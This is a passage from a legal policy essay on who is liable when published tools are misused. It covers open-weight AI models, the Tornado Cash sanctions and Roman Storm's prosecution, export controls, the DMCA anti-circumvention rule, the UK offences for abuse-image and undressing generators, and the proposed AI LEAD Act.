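Filtering would do little to protect an open-weight developer, because users can run the weights without the filter. It helped Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another lawsuit by authors. The judge assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, but the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, since Anthropic's software filtered both prompts and answers. An open-weight developer gives users the file that may contain such copies.

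In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A developer could be liable for a hosted model's answers even if the weights are not a copy, so that view does not by itself settle whether someone who only publishes the weights is liable.

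### When the test applies and when it drops out

The same model can raise both kinds of claim. Suppose a developer publishes an image model trained on billions of pictures, and testers can extract 200 registered photographs from it. If a court treats the weights as containing those photographs, the test doesn't apply to their owners' claims, however many lawful uses the model has. At $750 to $30,000 per work, damages would total $150,000 to $6 million. An order to stop distributing the file could be more serious, because the developer might have to retrain the model to remove the photographs.

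The test still applies to every other photographer's claim. If a user describes a photograph in detail and the model produces a very similar image, the user may have infringed, but the developer did not distribute that photograph. The photographer would have to show that the developer encouraged infringement or that the model had no substantial lawful use.

The test also protects the original developer when someone else adds the protected work. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on one illustrator's drawings may train it on the same few pictures hundreds of times, which makes memorisation much more likely. The hobbyist could then be directly liable for uploading the variant, even if it has lawful uses, but the original developer never distributed the drawings.

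Famous characters are harder to classify. An image model may draw Spider-Man from his name alone because it was trained on thousands of different pictures of him, without having memorised any one of them. Copyright can protect the character as well as the individual pictures. If the ability to draw him were enough to show that the weights contain a copy of him, most general image models would contain copies of hundreds of popular characters. Film studios could then sue over the weights directly, and the substantial non-infringing use test would protect developers from very few of the claims that matter most to them. Requiring a plaintiff to extract a close copy of a particular work would avoid that result, but it would also let a developer distribute a model that draws Spider-Man on request.

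Whether copying works for training is fair use is a separate question. Anthropic and Meta won on it in 2025, but a developer that wins on training could still infringe by distributing weights that contain the works. The developer could argue that the distribution is fair use too. The model's lawful uses would then matter again, because judges consider the purpose of the copying, but they would also weigh harm to the market for the originals, which is not part of the 1984 test.

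This way of avoiding the test is of little use outside copyright. Distributing a photograph without permission can be unlawful in itself, but distributing a model that can write phishing emails does not in itself defraud anyone. The victim of a later fraud would still need a reason to hold the developer responsible for what the fraudster did.

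## Tornado Cash: sanctions and prosecution over published code

Outside copyright law, the US government has acted against people who published software that criminals then used. Tornado Cash lets people move cryptocurrency anonymously, and since 2020 nobody has been able to change its central programs or switch them off. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in August 2022, and prosecutors charged two of its founders a year later. An appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs, but a jury convicted one founder, Roman Storm, on one of three charges.

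### How the mixer worked

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network that records every payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Users appear there under account numbers called addresses. Anyone who works out who owns an address can see every payment to and from it.

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which breaks the visible link between two addresses. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explained the steps:

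1. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a shared pool.
2. The user receives a secret key.
3. Whoever presents the key can withdraw 100 ether from the pool to a different address.

Because everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, an onlooker cannot tell who is making a withdrawal. As Cambridge Judge Business School points out, if 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, a withdrawal could belong to any of them.

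The pools are smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the blockchain. Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers uploaded the first ones in 2019 and could initially update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter, remove or control at least 20 of the contracts, including the pools.

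Other parts of the system stayed under human control. People usually need some ether in an address to pay the network's fee for a withdrawal, but sending it there from an old address would reveal the link they wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers paid the fee for them and deducted it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal. The developers wrote a registry of relayers, which they could still change. The registry collected a further fee from most relayed withdrawals and paid it to people who had locked up a token called TORN to vote on the project. Users could also use the pools directly, without a relayer.

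Some people had good reasons to use the mixer. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and Kevin Vitale used it after someone connected his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address. Thieves wanted the same anonymity, and deposits from legitimate users made the thieves harder to trace.

### Treasury's $7 billion

The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced on 8 August 2022 that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. It attributed over $455 million of this to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, and about $104 million to two other thefts. The thefts it named were about 8 per cent of the total.

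The $7 billion was almost certainly close to the value of everything people had deposited, lawful or not. The analysis firm Chainalysis put total deposits at just over $7.6 billion, according to Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity*. If $7 billion of that was laundered, 92 per cent of the money was criminal. But Chainalysis found that about 18 per cent had come from sanctioned entities and less than 11 per cent was stolen from other cryptocurrency services, which together make at most 29 per cent, or $2.2 billion. According to CoinDesk, another firm, Elliptic, calculated that criminals had laundered $1.54 billion through the mixer, about 20 per cent of Chainalysis's total.

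Almost all of the money in that 18 per cent arrived before the US had sanctioned the people who sent it, so most of those deposits probably broke no sanctions.

Three years later, an FBI tracing expert told the jury at Storm's trial that about half of the mixer's volume from 2020 to 2022 came from 16 major hacks and scams, according to the law firm Venable (2025). That share was much higher than the two firms had estimated, partly, perhaps, because investigators had identified more criminal addresses by then. Such estimates can change substantially. Chainalysis raised its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency received in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Levin (2025) told the Senate Banking Committee that the firm's estimate of the illicit share of all cryptocurrency transfers was a lower bound.

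The result of a usage-mix test could depend on which figure a court believed. Treasury's figure would leave about 8 per cent of the money lawful, just under the 10 per cent that Justice Breyer thought was enough in *Grokster*. The FBI expert's figure would leave up to half. The court would also have to decide whether to count money or people, because 16 hacks could supply half the money in the pools while the hackers made up a tiny fraction of the users.

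The security firm SlowMist found that 74.6 per cent of the funds stolen on Ethereum in the first half of 2022 went to Tornado Cash, FXStreet (2022) reported. This does not show what share of the mixer's users were thieves, because thieves could have sent most of their money there and still been a small minority of its users. Similarly, one image model could be the source of most fake nudes even if nearly all of its users made something else.

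All of these analysts were working from a public record of every deposit, which has no equivalent for open-weight models.

Treasury relied on an executive order that covers anyone who has "materially assisted" certain serious cybercrimes from abroad, or supplied technology in support of them. It therefore did not need to prove that any particular share of Tornado Cash's use was unlawful. A Treasury official also criticised Tornado Cash for failing to impose effective controls, a complaint similar to the one behind a safer-design test. By then, though, nobody could have added a control to the pools themselves.

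The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, though its pools kept running. Deposits fell by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the sanctions and the main website went offline, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

### Van Loon: code that nobody can own

Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued Treasury, arguing that it had exceeded its powers under a 1977 sanctions law, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. They lost in the trial court but won on 26 November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

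Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from it. Nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools. Even with the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a user of an unchangeable program has no one to contract with. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett also rejected the argument that the pools were a service, because a service involves human effort and he thought the pools were more like a tool.

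In *Van Loon*, the court interpreted one word in a sanctions law. Willett described the plaintiffs' reasons for wanting privacy, but the result did not depend on them. By his reasoning, Treasury could not block an unchangeable, ownerless program even if every user were a criminal. If the program had a foreign owner who had materially assisted cybercrime, lawful uses alone would not stop Treasury from blocking it. The capability test would give the opposite answer in both cases. Willett conceded that exempting uncontrollable technology from sanctions had real disadvantages, but he left it to Congress to change the law.

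The ruling is also narrow. The law firm Sidley (2024) noted that it binds courts in only one circuit and left the sanctions on Tornado Cash's changeable contracts in place. Another firm, BCLP, pointed out that many groups keep some control over the networks they run, so the ruling's reasoning would not seem to protect them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make their code upgradable may bring it back within Treasury's power. Developers who want to be able to fix dangerous faults therefore take on a legal risk they could avoid by walking away. The *Napster* decision similarly encouraged file-sharing companies to give up control.

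Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, and use of the mixer partly recovered.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August 2023. Dutch authorities had already arrested Pertsev. According to the law firm Foley, the three American charges were for conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The third charge called into question lawyers' general assumption that a service did not have to register with Treasury if it never held its customers' money.

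Prosecutors narrowed the charges in May 2025, after the Justice Department told them in a memorandum to stop using criminal cases to regulate cryptocurrency. They still argued at trial that people had repeatedly warned Storm that criminals were using the mixer, and that its emphasis on privacy was a "cover story". In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two.

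Separating three activities helps show what the case means for published code. First, the developers published the pools, which they could not change after 2020. Second, they maintained the software around the pools, such as the relayer registry. Third, some TORN holders earned fees through the registry, and prosecutors told the jury that the real money was in serving major criminals. In *Van Loon*, by contrast, Willett saw no evidence that Tornado Cash as an organisation received any fees.

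Prosecutors have focused on what Storm did after giving up control of the pools. In a letter to the judge in April 2026, they said he and his colleagues made over 250 changes to Tornado Cash's infrastructure during the period covered by the charges. They also said the group had discussed feasible ways to reduce crime and decided against them, and that Storm had falsely told victims he had little control. The letter appears in The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026).

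The verdict is therefore weak evidence that publishing code is a crime. It also does not show that publishing alone is safe, because the jury heard about the publishing together with the defendant's other conduct.

Prosecutors have found it easier to convict people who plainly ran a mixer. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The two founders of Samourai Wallet, which also ran a mixing service, pleaded guilty and were sentenced to five and four years.

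Storm's lawyers have asked the judge to consider *Cox v. Sony Music*. Prosecutors replied that the decision was "inapposite" because Cox had discouraged infringement and Storm had done nothing meaningful to prevent crime. That distinction is weak because neither *Grokster* nor *Cox* allows liability for a missing precaution alone. The alleged lies to victims distinguish the cases better.

A simpler reason to doubt that *Cox* helps Storm is that it concerns copyright, whereas prosecutors charged him under criminal statutes, and Congress can make knowledge enough for a crime. As Foley explains, one part of the money transmitting law forbids a person from transmitting funds that they know come from a crime or will support one. Storm can still argue that he never transmitted anything, because the pools moved the money automatically.

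In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges and suggested that it start in October. Storm's motion to dismiss the case was still pending before Judge Failla in April.

### Official promises to developers

In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, tried to reassure programmers by saying that writing code is not a crime. He added that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He also limited the use of the money transmitting law against people who did not know they needed a licence. But courts do not have to follow this policy, and a later administration can withdraw it. The policy also leaves open what makes a tool neutral, so a prosecutor could accept that a mixer is neutral in design and still argue that the people running it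 did not act neutrally.

A statute would give developers firmer protection. In January 2026, Senators Lummis and Wyden introduced the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*. Under the bill, developers who cannot move users' money on their own would not count as money transmitters, according to the campaign group Stand With Crypto's *S.3611* (2026). A developer's status would therefore depend on control of the money, regardless of how many users are criminals. The bill covers only money transmission laws, so developers could still be charged with conspiring to launder money.

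Legislators have since added its protections to the Clarity Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. The House passed a version in 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to the news site The Rage. The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026) reported that the text released in July kept the protections. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the largest US police organisation, the Fraternal Order of Police, dropped its opposition two days later, but the Senate majority leader doubted that the bill could pass before the August recess.

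### What carries over to model weights

Published weights resemble the pools in that their developer cannot take them back and anyone can use them. A government that sanctioned a set of weights could not disable existing copies, but it could probably persuade companies and other law-abiding users to avoid them.

Sanctions on model weights would do less to hinder criminals than the sanctions on Tornado Cash did. A mixer hides each user's funds among everyone else's, so thieves lose some of their cover when honest users leave. A fraudster's copy of a model works just as well when nobody else is using it. Sanctions on weights could therefore stop most lawful use with almost no effect on misuse.

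The comparison with *Van Loon* is weakest on ownership. Nobody claimed to own the pools, whereas many AI developers attach licences to their weights and some claim copyright in them. Treasury's definition of property expressly includes copyrights, and Willett agreed that people can own those. A developer can still own the copyright in weights it cannot recall, just as a record company still owns the copyright in a song it cannot retrieve from strangers' computers. But it is legally uncertain whether copyright covers weights at all, so a court might find that the developer has no property in the weights to block. That would be more likely if the developer had given up all rights in them.

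A licence that forbids infringement could therefore help a developer against an inducement claim but hurt it in a sanctions dispute. Its terms suggest that the developer still claims rights in the weights, which would help Treasury argue that it can block them.

A government also has more to act on with an open-weight model than with Tornado Cash. No participant in the Ethereum network can switch off the pools, but every copy of a model's weights is on a machine that somebody controls. A sharing site can delete its copy, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for customers. The developer usually has bank accounts, staff and a successor version in preparation. Treasury could sanction a foreign developer and block its assets without deciding who owns the weights the developer has already published. An American company that had downloaded the weights would then need to know whether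 the developer still had a legal interest in them.

Companies may soon have to answer that question. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

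In the Tornado Cash case, Treasury told Americans that they could still interact with the open-source code but could not use the mixer to pool money and make transactions. This distinction would be difficult to apply to AI. A programmer can study a mixer without sending money through it, but researchers who want to know how a model behaves generally have to run it, as ordinary users do.

Storm's case offers less direct precedent, since publishing an AI model does not require a money transmitter's licence. It is more useful as a warning to the many developers that also run their own models for paying customers. Publishing the weights does not reduce a developer's control over the version it hosts. If criminals used that version, the developer could not truthfully tell victims that it had been powerless to stop them, though it could say this about a copy running on someone else's computer.

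### Export controls: where the government can still act

Export controls are federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They can stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad but have generally exempted material that anyone can obtain.

The Biden administration followed that approach in a January 2025 rule on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

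An exemption of this kind depends on whether the weights are published, not on what the model can do. Under the January rule, a developer might have needed a licence to send powerful weights privately to one foreign laboratory, but not to post the same weights where anyone, including that laboratory, could download them. The exemption makes practical sense once the weights are online, because requiring a licence to export them then accomplishes nothing. Before publication, a licence requirement could still make a difference, because the developer can still keep the weights private.

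Requiring a licence at that stage would have a serious drawback. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States, where people can get a model without anyone exporting it.

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only when applied at points where someone can still refuse access. Companies that host models can refuse it, as Anthropic showed when it shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Access to advanced chips can also be refused, and people need these chips to train the largest models and to run them for many users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act,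 but it calls for the government to abandon export controls that impose serious costs without achieving their aims.

Export controls are especially awkward for weights from abroad, because an American export licence cannot stop a company in Beijing from posting a file. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested in the summer of 2026 that they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on the output of another. The US government could restrict a Chinese developer's access to American chips and hosted models, which might delay its next release. It could also pressure American companies that host the weights, and Lawfare describes proposals to make those hosts liable. Neither step would affect a person who already has the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them.

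## Laws against tools made for abuse: circumvention devices and sexual-image generators

Judges made most of the copyright rules described so far, and the US government had to apply older statutes to Tornado Cash. A legislature can also write a law for one kind of tool. The US Congress did this in 1998 for devices that break the digital locks on films and music, and the UK Parliament did it in 2026 for AI tools that make sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented. Under both laws, a tool can be illegal even if it has some lawful uses.

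### Three conditions, any one of which is enough

Film studios and record companies encrypt their works so that only approved players can open them. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the same law that created the safe harbour for internet providers, Congress banned trade in tools that defeat such protection. Section 1201(a)(2), as printed in *Copyright Law of the United States*, covers any technology, product, service, device, component or part that meets one of three conditions:

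- Its maker "primarily designed or produced" it to circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The seller, or someone acting in concert with the seller and with the seller's knowledge, markets it for circumvention.

Congress set a design test, a use test and an inducement test, and a product that fails any one of them is illegal.

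The design condition differs from both the capability test and the safer-design test because it concerns what the maker built the product to do. A maker can fail it even if customers find better uses for the product, and can pass it without building in any precautions. The phrase "commercially significant" in the use condition comes from the Betamax case, but the condition is much stricter. Sony's recorder needed only to be capable of significant lawful use, whereas section 1201 bans a product whose lawful uses are real but limited. The marketing condition resembles the inducement rule that the Supreme Court adopted in *Grokster* seven years later. Under the marketing condition, a customer's own posts would count against a seller only if the two were acting together, which also answers the dispute over Midjourney's publicity.

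The combination largely addresses the worry that companies would respond to an inducement rule only by being more careful about what they say, because a company that advertises nothing can still be held liable for what it designed.

### A DVD copier with lawful uses

321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs. Film studios encrypt their DVDs, so the software had to decrypt a film before copying it. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), the company told a federal court in California that customers wanted to back up discs they had bought, copy films that were out of copyright, and take excerpts that fair use allows. Those uses would probably have satisfied the 1984 substantial non-infringing use test.

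Judge Illston ruled against 321 Studios because one part of its software did nothing except decrypt, and section 1201 applies to parts as well as whole products. She held that a customer's later lawful use of the film was no defence for the company that sold the tool. 321 Studios had to stop selling the software and then offered a version without the decryption part.

Congress had therefore put the argument about separable parts into copyright law before Ricoh won with it in its patent case. A similar statute for AI would cover an adapter that only makes fake nudes, even if its maker bundled it with an ordinary image model.

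The ruling most hurt customers with lawful reasons to copy, some of whom Congress had tried to protect. *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a chapter in a legal reference work, explains that to preserve fair use, Congress did not ban breaking locks that restrict what people do with a work they have lawfully acquired, only the tools for breaking them. In practice this helps only buyers who can write their own software, since nobody may legally sell them the tools.

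That loss is a serious objection to a ban on DVD copiers, but a much weaker one to a ban on AI models adapted to make images of child abuse, because almost nobody except investigators and safety testers has a lawful reason to use such models.

### How many variants exist

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models built to imitate real people on two public sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, which is popular for image models. They first collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", because an initial check had shown that almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. They found 34,439 such models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploaders had labelled 80 per cent as adapters of one common type. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer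 than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then excluded rarely downloaded variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants imitated real people. Of those people, 96 per cent were women.

The 34,439 figure is not a count of undressing tools. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude". The tags probably undercount sexual models, because both sites restricted sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures, so they could not check what the models produced. They also could not see models shared privately.

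The study shows that a test based on the mix of uses would be unreliable for a base model, the general model from which others make variants. Among the Stable Diffusion variants examined, those imitating real people accounted for 8.5 per cent of all downloads on Civitai but only 0.05 per cent of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. A court could reach opposite conclusions about Stable Diffusion depending on which site it considered, and neither figure covers people who run the base model at home. The study is much better evidence about individual variants, because an uploader who names a model after an actress and tags it "nude" has made its intended use clear.

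The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, says it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the charity also found a single web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

### The UK offence for child abuse image generators

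Making, possessing or distributing child abuse images is a crime in the UK, whether or not AI produced them. But according to the factsheet, the law did not cover the adapted models themselves, which some offenders sell for large profits.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so it includes a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

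Someone charged with possessing or supplying such a model has a defence if they prove they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The person who made or adapted the model cannot use this defence. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a separate defence.

A model-sharing site that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This resembles the *Napster* rule. *Cox* put that rule in doubt for US copyright law, but Parliament was free to adopt a similar one for a different harm.

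The offence also covers a person who adapts a model at home and never shares it. Prosecutors can charge that person even before the model has produced an image, but they will have difficulty finding someone who keeps the model on a private computer.

The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but only some of its provisions took effect that June. In late August, the official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked all three offences for child abuse image generators as not in force.

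### Undressing tools

A second offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools that make fake intimate images of real people. Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike the offence for child abuse image generators, this offence does not cover possession alone.

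The test is whether a reasonable person, taking account of all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A prosecutor therefore does not need incriminating emails like those in *Grokster*. A model's name, tags and sample pictures could be enough, whatever its maker privately intended.

A defendant can still avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the subject's consent. This is a safer-design test with the burden of proof on the defendant, as in Judge Posner's *Aimster* opinion. But a defendant needs this defense only if a reasonable person would regard the thing as an undressing tool, so the defense does not impose a general duty on everyone who publishes an image model.

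The defence will be easier to use for a hosted service than for an open-weight variant. A company that offers adults a way to make nude pictures of themselves can check that the person in the photograph is the customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can check nothing once someone has downloaded the weights. Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who discouraged sexual use in a model's description but mentioned no measures to prevent it. A court is unlikely to accept that such a request amounts to taking all reasonable steps, and it might conclude that the only adequate step was not to publish the weights.

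The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October. The offence does not cover tools for making degrading but non-intimate pictures. In December, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asked whether victims need more protection from image abuse, including the misuse of non-intimate pictures.

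Many other laws punish people for what they do with the images but don't ban the tools. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. South Korea punishes people for creating, possessing or watching sexual deepfakes, and Australian federal law punishes people for transmitting them (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe duties under EU law to make AI-generated media identifiable and to operate a system for taking down user content.

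These laws don't apply to the model's developer unless it also publishes or hosts the images. Their weakness is that the police must act against users one at a time, while a single uploader can supply thousands. One person had uploaded 975 of the models in the Oxford study, so prosecuting the most active uploaders might remove a noticeable share of the supply, although others could still repost copies.

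### Why the variant is illegal and the base model usually is not

The developer of a base model such as Stable Diffusion did not make it for producing illegal images, even though it can be used that way. A hobbyist who trains the model to undress people has adapted it for that purpose. Both UK offences depend on this difference, so courts do not have to estimate what share of the base model's users are offenders.

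An earlier draft of the Northern Ireland offence, in UK Parliament's *CPB Amendments for Lords Committee batch 2*, made the point more clearly. Under it, making a generator included adapting something that was not a generator so that it became one. The drafters therefore assumed that an offender could start with an innocent model. The wording later changed to "make or adapt", but the government described this as a drafting change in Hansard's record of the debate, *Report (2nd Day)* (2026).

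The government's factsheet goes further, saying that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers". This overstates the statute, which has no exemption for developers. A company that trained a model from scratch to make abuse images would plainly commit the offence. So might a company that adapted its own general model for that purpose and released the model and the adaptation together. Developers of ordinary image models are safe because their models are not made to produce abuse images.

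A variant can also be borderline. Suppose someone publishes a model that imitates an actress and shows her fully clothed in every sample picture. Some people would use it for parody or fan art, and others to make fake nudes. Under section 1201's use condition, a court would have to estimate whether the lawful uses were more than limited. Under the UK's reasonable-person test, a court would look at the circumstances in which the uploader offered the model, and could acquit the uploader if nothing pointed to sexual use. Someone supplying an undressing tool could exploit this by saying as little as possible about it, though customers would then have more trouble finding out what it does.

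### Whether the developer should have filtered its training data

In March 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that people can easily manipulate into producing the same images, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). In an earlier debate, a speaker noted that Stanford researchers had found child abuse material in datasets used to train Stable Diffusion, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Critics of base developers can point out that Stable Diffusion's developer chose the training data and could have removed this material before release. Unlike a filter on a hosted service, the effect of removing it would stay with the published weights until someone trained the model on such material.

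The argument is very strong for the abuse images themselves. They have no lawful value to a model's users, and the only work in removing them is finding them. A developer that copied such images might also be directly liable for possessing them, even if the model had lawful uses.

The argument is weaker if it means that developers should also remove lawful nudity and pornography. Doing so might make the model worse at medical illustration or life drawing, and a court would have to weigh that loss against the abuse prevented. The benefit is also uncertain, because people who adapt models for abuse add their own material, which the original developer had no chance to remove. Hawkins and colleagues say that fine-tuning is so effective that it is difficult for open-model developers to prevent deepfakes completely. Filtering could still deter people who would not go to the trouble of fine-tuning.

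A developer that skipped an easy filter may have been careless, but it has not made its model *for* abuse. The UK offence for child abuse image generators concerns purpose and carries up to five years in prison. If "for" also covered careless developers, every publisher of a general image model would be unsure whether it was committing a serious crime. A civil claim or a regulator's fine would suit carelessness better, because the penalty could reflect how easy the precaution was.

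Developers have also had a good excuse for not checking whether their filters worked, because generating a test image could be a crime. According to the factsheet, the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. Today's Family Lawyer reported that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said letting trusted organisations examine models would help make AI systems "safe at the source". As authorised testing becomes available, developers who publish image models without it will find it harder to argue that they took reasonable care.

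Peers also considered a duty aimed at general-purpose models. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers would have required providers to assess the risk that people would use their generative AI services to create child abuse images. The Act's sections on image generators contain no such duty. The amendment's explanatory note refers to "services", so it is unclear whether the duty would have applied to a developer that only publishes weights.

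## Current proposals on liability for AI models

The UK's new offences apply to people who make or supply tools for abuse, so they mostly do not cover developers of general-purpose models. Other legislatures have considered rules that would cover them. Some of these rules would let victims sue over how a developer designed its model. Others impose process duties, which require a developer to assess and report dangers and let the government fine it for failing to do so, even if nobody is hurt. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal bills, but California, New York and Illinois had enacted process duties, and the European Union's new rules on defective products were days from taking effect.

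### The AI LEAD Act: suing over a model's design

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court much as they already sue the makers of cars and power tools. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. In June 2026, the *AI LEAD Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us listed no later action.

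The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, with no exemption for small developers or open-source software. It applies to "sale or distribution", so posting weights free of charge would be covered. The harms it covers include physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A fraud victim or a woman whose face appears in a fake nude could therefore sue.

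A developer would be liable if any of the following was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise that the developer made about it.
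- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

A product's design is defective if the plan behind it is unsafe, so that every copy shares the flaw. Many American courts decide this by asking whether the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. The AI LEAD Act adopts that approach for claims about careless design. The victim must prove that an alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is the safer-design test, except that Judge Posner put the burden of proof on the provider in *Aimster*, not on the victim.

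The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and skills that the developer did not expect the model to have. A victim could therefore argue that a developer should have removed abuse images from its training data. It would be harder to argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers, because the bill defines design as the characteristics of the product, and a hosted model can have the same weights as a published one. If courts accepted that distinction, a developer could lose a design claim for failing to filter its training data but not for publishing the weights.

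Because few safeguards survive fine-tuning, a victim would often be unable to point to an alternative design. The bill makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. A model built only to make fake nudes would probably qualify, so its victims would not have to describe a safer version.

The last of the four grounds is harsher because it imposes strict liability, making the developer liable even if it took every possible care. The requirement to prove an alternative design refers only to claims about careless design, and the bill does not define a "defective condition". A court might still apply the requirement to strict liability claims. If it did not, an open-weight developer could be held liable for a danger it could not have removed.

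Warnings do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because the person reading them already intends to misuse the model. They are more useful to a hospital that might otherwise rely on a model that is bad at diagnosis.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, is broadly similar. It would require developers and deployers (the businesses and people who put a system to use) to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

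### When someone else changes the weights

A substantial modification is a change to a finished product large enough to shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the person who changed it. If a factory owner cuts the guard off a saw and someone is then injured, the manufacturer will want to argue that the owner is responsible. For open-weight models, the definition may decide most cases, because people download the weights largely to change them.

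Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated that change.

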